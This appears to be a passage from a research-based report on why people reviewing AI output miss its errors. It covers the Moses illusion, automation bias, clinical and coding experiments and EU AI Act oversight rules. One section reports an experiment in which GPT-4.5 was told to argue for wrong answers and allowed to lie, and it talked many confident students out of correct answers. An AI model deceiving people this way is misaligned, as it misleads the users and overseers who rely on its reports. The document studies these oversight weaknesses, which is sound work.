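In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most said two. The participants knew that in the Bible Noah took the animals, because they said so when asked directly afterwards. The researchers had also warned them, with an example, that some questions would have something wrong with them. According to an article by the psychologist Lisa Fazio in The Conversation, 80 per cent still missed the error. Across the experiment's four questions of this kind, people missed the error 52 per cent of the time, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach. Psychologists call this effect the *Moses illusion*, and they call the general failure to use what one knows *knowledge neglect*.

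People are much more likely to miss a wrong word when it is close to the right one. When Erickson and Mattson asked about Nixon's ark instead of Moses's, the illusion disappeared. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, found that people usually accepted a question about Louis Armstrong's famous line on first setting foot on the moon. One common explanation is that readers check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember. Moses would pass this check because he and Noah are both leaders from the early books of the Bible, and Louis Armstrong would pass because he shares a surname with Neil.

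AI-generated errors tend to be like putting Moses on the ark instead of Noah, which is easier to miss than putting Nixon there. The invented book in the Deloitte report was attributed to a real professor in the field, and most of the false quotations in *Noland* were attributed to real cases. A language model produces text that fits its context, so its errors usually fit too, and a reviewer who checks only for a rough match will not notice them.

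Later experiments give broadly similar rates. Undergraduates at Duke University missed the error in 41 per cent of distorted questions when they knew the relevant facts, according to Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020). Speckmann and Unkelbach had 200 people answer 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and included the option "This question can't be answered in this form" in each one. They then tested each person's knowledge and excluded the questions whose facts that person didn't know. This lowered the share of distorted questions people fell for only from 54 to 52 per cent, so ignorance explained very little of the error rate.

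Fazio's own experiments come closer to reviewing a document. Her team wrote short stories containing true and false facts. In one, a character says that Saturn is the largest planet, when it is Jupiter. Some participants read the stories a sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30 per cent of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70 per cent. The probability that they noticed an error, given that they knew enough to catch it, was therefore at most about 0.43 (30/70). The simple model used 0.5 for the same step, and these readers' only task was to look for errors.

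Several obvious remedies did little or made things worse. When Fazio's team played the stories as slower audio to give people more time to think, listeners repeated more of the false facts in a later quiz. Printing the key information in red and telling people to pay particular attention to it had the same effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered people up to €12 for right answers and deducted money for wrong ones. In their two experiments with payment, people on the highest rate fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 distorted questions, against 8.9 for people who got no bonus. The people on the highest rate mostly chose "don't know" more often, and didn't give significantly more correct answers.

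Changing the task helped more. Erickson and Mattson cut the rate from 52 to 26.5 per cent by turning the questions into statements that began with the false name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asking whether each was true or false. Fazio's readers also absorbed fewer false facts when they had to edit the story and mark inaccuracies. A person reading a report for its argument is more like someone answering the Moses question than someone marking statements true or false. Judging the report sentence by sentence finds more errors, but it takes much longer and still misses many.

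Experts catch more of these errors, but not all of them. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history distorted questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own subject, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. They can hardly have skipped over those words, so they missed errors that they had read and knew enough to catch.

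Missing an error can also damage a reviewer's knowledge. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked a false detail were more likely to give it as an answer in a later quiz. Fazio's team tested people two weeks before they read the stories, and found that they picked up false facts just as readily when they had known the right answer as when they had not. A reviewer who lets an error through may therefore be less likely to catch it next time. Some people who knew the truth beforehand will also fail the knowledge test afterwards, and researchers will then leave them out. Bottoms and colleagues think most studies underestimate the illusion for this reason.

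Frequent errors may be another reason the experiments overstate how well reviewers catch them. Half the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's quiz were distorted, and Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch more errors when errors are common. A finished report should contain far fewer errors, so real reviewers may well do worse than the volunteers.

People who fall for the illusion are not always completely taken in. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had people answer quickly while doing a second task, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. Some people avoided the illusion immediately. Those who answered a distorted question as if it were sound were less confident than people answering a normal one, even in the hurried first round. A reviewer may therefore feel a slight doubt that never becomes an objection. Asking reviewers to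 mark every passage that made them hesitate, however briefly, might catch a few errors that a request for definite mistakes would miss, though with more false alarms.

### Giving up a right answer

A reviewer who notices that the AI's work conflicts with what they know still has to decide who is right. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on this. People answered 30 quiz questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and gave it permission to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

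The adviser built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21 per cent. On that question, they switched to the adviser's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 per cent if it had been right on two, and 61 per cent if it had been wrong on all four. People who are nearly guessing change their minds easily, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The students did learn from the adviser's record, but less than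 four wrong answers in a row would justify.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no feedback, and the adviser's record no longer had an effect. The adviser that had always been right won 90 per cent of the time, the one that had been right half the time won 88 per cent, and the one that had always been wrong won 89 per cent.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most relevant to reviewers who know something. For the fifth question, the researchers chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students discussed the question with the AI as before, while the others saw only a one-line message presenting the wrong answer as correct. Of those who had the conversation, 42 per cent abandoned their right answer, compared with 17 per cent of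 those who saw the message. Fewer than 3 per cent would have switched by chance. The table divides these results by the AI's record and by whether students had learned the correct answers along the way.

| Form of the advice | Told the correct answers? | Gave up a right answer after four rounds of right advice | Gave up a right answer after four rounds of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
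| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still talked 48 per cent of students out of an answer they had been nearly certain of. The difference between 48 and 38 per cent is small enough to be chance, so the AI's record seems to have made no difference. Feedback protected students from the AI that had been wrong, but it also made them more likely to give up a correct answer on the word of one that had been right. Two thirds did so after seeing it proved right four times.

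Reviewers seldom get feedback of this kind. They can learn about the AI from the errors they catch, but usually nobody tells them about the ones they miss. The students also made little use of what they could work out for themselves. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the AI won 81 per cent of its disagreements when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong, so students resisted some of its false claims. Yet they were no more guarded with it on the last question. They may have trusted their own judgment enough to keep an answer, but not enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

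The fourth experiment used online volunteers and gave everyone feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant whom the researchers had asked to argue for a given answer. People were again confident about the fifth question, at 90 per cent on average, but this time only half had it right. Of those who did, GPT-5 talked 63 per cent out of the right answer and human advisers 33 per cent. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 42 per cent from the third experiment, because the participants and the model were different and no adviser had been wrong more than half the time.

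People who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly got more questions on those subjects right, but they were no harder to talk out of a right answer. Few of them were specialists, as only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced". People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to talk out of a right answer.

These results do not show that an AI can talk four in ten experts out of what they know. The students answered about half of the quiz questions correctly, no better than guessing, so many of their confident right answers were probably intuitions that happened to be correct. Someone who has spent years with a body of case law has firmer knowledge to rely on. The students also earned nothing for being right, and the AI was instructed to defend false answers, which an ordinary assistant is not. Even with that instruction, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded.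 One question asked when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. When the model had to argue for day 5 instead of day 9, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. Clinical trials have tested how doctors respond to wrong AI advice, which is closer to professional review.

A finished document resembles the one-line message more than the conversation, because a reader who objects gets no reply. A reviewer who has a doubt and asks the AI about it is more likely to drop a valid objection. In the simple model, a reviewer had a 12 per cent chance of catching the error. If every reviewer who noticed it first discussed it with the AI, and 42 per cent then dropped the objection, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent. A reviewer can avoid this by checking the point in a source that the AI did not write.

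### Do more reviewers help?

In the simple model, extra reviewers help less when they all know the same things. If three independent reviewers each have a 12 per cent chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 per cent. If the three have identical knowledge, the chance is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 24 per cent.

Reviewers can also overlook the same things. Nearly everyone notices the error when a question puts Nixon on the ark, but few notice when it puts Moses there, so a second reader is likely to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that half of all errors are glaring and half are subtle, and that someone who knows the relevant fact notices 90 per cent of the glaring ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The average is still 50 per cent, so a single reviewer's chance of catching an error stays at 12 per cent, but using three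 reviewers now raises that chance by less.

| What the three reviewers have in common | Chance that at least one catches the error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| They all find the same errors subtle | 29% |
| They all know the same facts | 24% |
| Both | 18% |

The figures are invented, but they suggest that a second and third reviewer should know different things from the first. Everyone probably finds much the same errors subtle, because the Moses illusion affects people in general. An organisation can do little about that, but it can choose reviewers with different knowledge. The chance that at least one of three reviewers knows the fact is 30 per cent if they share a background, and 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, if their knowledge is unrelated. A lawyer, a programmer and a former caseworker would be a better panel for a report on welfare software than three lawyers, provided that each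 of them reads the whole report. If they divide it by subject, each passage again has only one reader.

The timing of discussion between reviewers also matters. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, an ordinary person arguing for a wrong answer persuaded a third of the confident, correct participants to abandon theirs. The only reviewer who knows the relevant fact might likewise give in to two colleagues who see no problem. Each reviewer should therefore write down their objections before the group meets, so that someone can look up every point, including those only one person raised.

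## How does working with an AI change how carefully people check?

Reviewers can apply what they know only to the passages they examine. The people who missed the error in the question about Moses and the ark had read the question, and nobody had told them that its author was usually right. Someone reviewing an AI's work often has good reason to think most of it is correct, and may check it less closely as a result. Much of the early research on this effect concerns aviation, where pilots had to monitor the computers that had taken over monitoring the instruments.

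### Watching a computer that watches the gauges

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps, and watched four gauges. When a gauge's pointer drifted off centre, a computer usually corrected it within four seconds. Sometimes it did nothing, and the person then had about ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers warned everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to concentrate on the other two jobs.

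Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. In one group, the computer always fixed the same number of them, 14 for half of the people and 9 for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but after that, people in the alternating group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Their catch rate passed 80 per cent after the first 40 minutes, while the constant group's rate stayed low.

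Having fewer faults to find does not seem to explain the difference. Within the steady group, people who had seven faults to catch in ten minutes did no better than people who had two, although with so few participants the study could have missed a modest difference. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but never caught up.

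*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported on 40 people and included a second experiment in which watching the gauges was the only job. People then caught the computer's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was, so they could evidently see a drifting pointer when they had nothing else to do. When people had three jobs, they focused on the two that the computer was not handling, as the researchers had told them to.

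Most people who review AI-assisted work also have other tasks, as the opposing lawyers in *Noland* did. The second experiment suggests assigning the checking to someone whose only task with the document is to check it. It is weaker evidence of how long such a person would stay alert through a 237-page report, because each session lasted only half an hour.

The computer in these experiments missed one fault in eight even at its best, which is poor by present standards, but the 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem with systems that are right 99 per cent of the time. The finding about changeable reliability is not very reassuring either. People could notice when the simulator's computer was performing badly during a ten-minute period because pointers stayed out of place, whereas a language model's prose is usually just as fluent when the content is wrong.

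### Missing what the computer misses, and doing what it says

People using an automated aid can make *errors of omission*, where they fail to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it, and *errors of commission*, where they follow the aid's advice even though other available information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, looked for both in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they recruited 80 students and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students who used only the instruments did better, and the response rates of students with the aid were not "even close" to theirs.

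The same two errors occur in document review. Suppose a citation checker marks 10 of 150 references as doubtful. A reviewer who looks up those 10 and passes the other 140 commits an error of omission if the software missed a fake. A reviewer commits an error of commission by deleting a genuine reference because the software marked it, even though the publisher's page for it is open on another screen.

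Almost all the errors that incidental catches prevent are errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem the software didn't flag. Chris Rudge found the invented book without any software pointing to it, and a reviewer who looked only where the software pointed would have missed it. Training seems to help less with these errors than with errors of commission, in which people follow the software's bad advice. In a later study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One plausible reason is that people who have been warned can check an aid's advice against another source, but have no starting point when the aid gives no advice.

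Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid had missed and to follow it when it was wrong.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. On this account, people have limited attention and take it away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The effects appear in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove complacency. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, whereas in the crew study training did reduce errors of commission. Perhaps the safest reading of the two together is that training can make people more careful about advice they have received but does little to make them look for problems the machine has not pointed out.

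### Trained doctors and planted mistakes

Recent trials have used language models in place of cockpit aids. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the rest.

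Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

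These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the group given wrong advice must have got the first-choice diagnosis right only about 62 per cent of the time, nearly 29 points below the control group. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still, because using ChatGPT was optional and about 70 per cent of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

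Everyone in the trial had taken the AI course, so it could not test whether such training works, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that it doesn't. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The result does show that 20 hours of instruction, part of it on judging AI output critically, does not make doctors immune to AI errors. The physicians also knew they were in a study, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, so they had more chances to become suspicious than most reviewers do.

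### Would any wrong answer have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to how Qazi and colleagues interpret the trial. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a drop in accuracy after wrong advice from ChatGPT does not show that people defer to machines in particular. A wrong note from a colleague or a misprint in a textbook might have lowered accuracy as much.

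The trial's design does not settle the objection. It compared wrong advice from an AI with right advice from the same AI, so the difference in scores combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians would have scored 79 per cent on these cases without AI, the sound recommendations raised their scores by about 6 points and the flawed set lowered them by about 6. If they would have scored 70 per cent without AI, even the flawed set raised their scores slightly.

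Two more groups would settle the question. One would diagnose the same cases without recommendations, to show how much harm the wrong ones do. The other would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attributed to a colleague. If that group did as badly as the group told that the advice came from an AI, the problem would be wrong advice in general. If it did better, the AI label itself would be adding to the harm.

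In one version of the second comparison, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, and told some of them that the advice came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whichever label it had, which supports the objection. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that physicians "were not able to effectively filter inaccurate advice".

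A much larger experiment found that the label sometimes matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an automated grading system had. The mark was always wrong. The student had answered four of the five questions correctly in one version and only one in the other, so the fair marks were 8 and 2. The teachers could see which answers were right on a list beside the exercise, so they needed no special knowledge to find the error.

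When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the human label (the unadjusted difference is about 14 per cent). When the 5 was too generous, the average gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI label therefore made teachers less likely to correct an unfairly low mark, but had no clear effect when the mark was unfairly high.

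The error that teachers left uncorrected under the human label also bears on the objection. The harsh mark was 3 points too low. On average, teachers who thought it came from a colleague removed a little over half of that error, and teachers who thought it came from an AI removed a little under half. The AI label therefore plainly accounts for the smaller part of the error that remained. Some of the rest may reflect how these teachers grade anyway, since the experiment had no group that saw the exercise without a suggested mark.

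It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' thinking the AI competent. However, they also report that teachers in both versions rated human graders as more able than the AI, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also asked for these ratings only after the teachers had given their marks, so teachers who had just let a low mark stand may have been more inclined to describe its source as competent. The evidence for the effect of the label itself is stronger, because each teacher saw a label chosen at random.

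The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are the best at overseeing it.

The objection is largely right, and it changes the remedy for anyone organising a review. Reminding people that AI makes mistakes deals with the small part of the problem that comes from the label. The larger part arises whenever people see a proposed answer before working out their own, so the obvious remedy is to have them work out their own first.

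### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Psychologists call such a requirement *cognitive forcing*. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 German-speaking participants. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from what they believed was a working AI. The researchers told them it had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that it was right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further hint that something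 had broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had predicted that the second group would be better at overruling the AI when it was wrong.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten. In those last ten, people who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while people who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of the expected benefit of judging first.

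In the group that judged first, people's first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, but they then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed. The mismatched pictures can't easily explain this, because they were already on the screen for the first answers. As the AI got worse, people's confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which slipped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. They had read that the system was 96 per cent accurate, and they seem to have explained the growing number of disagreements by doubting themselves. Jones and colleagues likewise found that students failed to discount a bad adviser unless someone told them the right answers along the way.

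After the experiment, only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Experience made no difference to the results.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first ten cases the pair failed the first standard, because the AI alone was right 90 per cent of the time and the pair 81 per cent. In the other 30 cases the pair did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone.

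The study has clear limits. Real systems rarely fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine and other tests to consult. Its findings still agree with earlier work, including a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) of AI-drafted replies to patients in primary care.

Judging first may still be worthwhile if somebody keeps the first answers. Suppose that doctors working alone classify 75 per cent of heart sounds correctly, that an AI classifies 90 per cent correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The doctors will disagree with the AI in 30 per cent of cases, because one is right and the other wrong in 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3 of them. As the AI gets worse, disagreements become more common.

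| Share of cases the AI gets right | Disagreements one doctor sees in 10 cases | Disagreements among 24 doctors in 240 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 72 |
| 60% | 4 to 5 | 108 |
| 50% | 5 | 120 |
| 0% | 7 to 8 | 180 |

A single doctor could hardly tell three disagreements from four or five, and might blame the extra ones on a run of hard cases. A hospital that pooled everyone's first answers would see disagreements rise from 72 to 108, far too large a jump to be chance. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice when a system goes wrong. Pooling would also work for documents. If several reviewers each wrote down what they expected a contract summary to say before reading the AI's version, a manager could see a rise in disagreements that each reviewer had explained away.

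Telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped with the first ten heart sounds, where they overruled an AI that was usually right. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. How hard someone checks is evidently separate from how far they defer to the AI, so a reviewer can skim a passage because the AI seems confident in it and then change a correct figure on a hunch.

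### Checks that could not have found the error

In the heart-sound study, participants had little to do except listen and decide, but someone reviewing software can run the code, write tests, read it line by line or ask the AI about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how people use these options. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote code directly into the file.

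The researchers controlled what the agent produced in each of the six tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The instructions told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

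Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent); the researchers lost the outcome of one task. Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had succeeded, since they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79 per cent).

Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40, they tested something that one of the requirements made risky, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants looked at that evidence but did not understand what it meant in five of the 35 tasks. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects without a targeted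 test.

One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the total should have been zero. The instructions mentioned refunds, so participants needed no outside knowledge to think of this test, but they did have to ask which requirements the passing check had not covered.

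Participants who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so the figures do not show that participants would have found the missed defects if they had looked for five more minutes.

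After three tasks, the researchers told participants how their solutions had fared. The next table compares the silent defects before and after that point.

| How far participants got with the silent defect | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something relevant to a requirement | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
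| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People checked just as often in both halves, but their checks were more effective in the second. The most striking improvement was in recognising defects. Participants who had the evidence in front of them understood it 11 times out of 15 in the first half and 19 times out of 20 in the second. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and the study had no comparison group that went without the results. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, so the results seem to have changed how people worked without making them much less sure of what they handed in.

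A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after an obvious failure than on those that came before one. If the effect is real, a reviewer who finds a fake citation on page 10 will read page 11 more carefully but may be back to normal by page 20. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

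People fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the refund task but only 8 per cent of those in the hardest task. The 39 per cent is an average over a handful of planted errors, so it is not a general catch rate for code.

Agents that work on their own for longer will probably make careful checking harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the person using an agent is expected to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and judge whether those actions are safe, all at once. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People who have to approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them (*approval fatigue*). The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct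 if it passed its tests. It is a position paper with no new experiment, but the situation it describes is close to the flight simulator of 1992, because in both the person has several jobs, the machine handles one of them well, and the person's attention goes to the others.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or help decide who receives public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the article as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and stay alert to automation bias. The article would usually not cover an ordinary AI assistant used to draft a consultant's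 report or a legal brief.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty would begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

The article's only requirement about automation bias is that the system's design enable overseers to remain aware of it. The experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone will help much. The people at the flight simulator knew that the computer would miss some faults, the physicians in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and the programmers knew that a passing check guaranteed nothing. A supplier could do more by telling overseers what an automatic check did not test, or how often they disagree with the system.

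Article 14 has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone, so adding a second person is not enough by itself. Separate verification is more promising, because neither person can then take the other's agreement as a reason to stop looking.

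## How many errors do attentive reviewers find, and why do rare ones escape?

People may check an AI's work less closely because they trust it, but even careful reviewers miss errors. Medical journals measured how many long before language models existed, by planting mistakes in research papers and sending the papers to their regular reviewers. The results give a rough idea of what competent people find when no AI is involved.

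### Planted mistakes in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Some of the reviewers did not know they were part of an experiment. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, so the low scores probably weren't due to reviewers trying less hard on a paper they knew was a test.

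In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They invented a trial of a migraine drug, wrote it up with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and received reviews from 203 people. On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments also tested whether training helps. The researchers randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent each of them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomisation,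 a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with under 40 per cent of those who did not reject it.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only for a while. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on BMJ reviewers, found that the two trained groups caught an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors straight after their courses, while the untrained group caught 2.13. Six months later there was no sign of a benefit. Seniority may not help much either. When editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rated 2,856 reviews by 306 regular reviewers, neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal predicted a better rating, although the ratings did not measure how many errors reviewers found.

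All these figures count only the errors reviewers wrote down. Reviewers probably noticed somewhat more, since someone who has found a fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest. Errors of method also take judgement to recognise, so people might do better with plain contradictions.

Reviewers can miss most errors even when asked to look for them. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure. The study contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot all be true, and nobody had planted them. One table gave the change in patients' oxygen consumption as −29.3 ml a minute, when it had gone from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7. In another, 18.1 per cent of 200 patients were listed as having a certain problem, which would be 36.2 people. The researchers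 asked 260 volunteers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. On average the volunteers found 4.7 per cent of them, and 62 per cent of the volunteers found none.

Half of these readers were students, and none had anything at stake. But even those who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes on the task found only 11.5 per cent of the errors. The way they read the paper may explain much of this. Afterwards, only 30 per cent described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had been comparing the treatment groups or looking for conclusions, which is how people normally read a paper.

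| Experiment | People who reviewed | Errors in the paper | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 planted | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 major, planted | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 607 enrolled | 9 major, planted | 2.6 to 3.0 (29 to 33%) |
| Cole and colleagues, 2015 | 260 | 39, not planted | 1.8 (5%) |

### Nine errors or one

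Finding three of nine errors may be enough for a journal to reject a paper. In the 2004 report, 76 per cent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they found only about two of the nine major errors on average. If a reviewer has an independent 29 per cent chance of finding each error, the probability of finding at least one of nine is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95 per cent. If the paper has only one error, the probability of finding it is 29 per cent.

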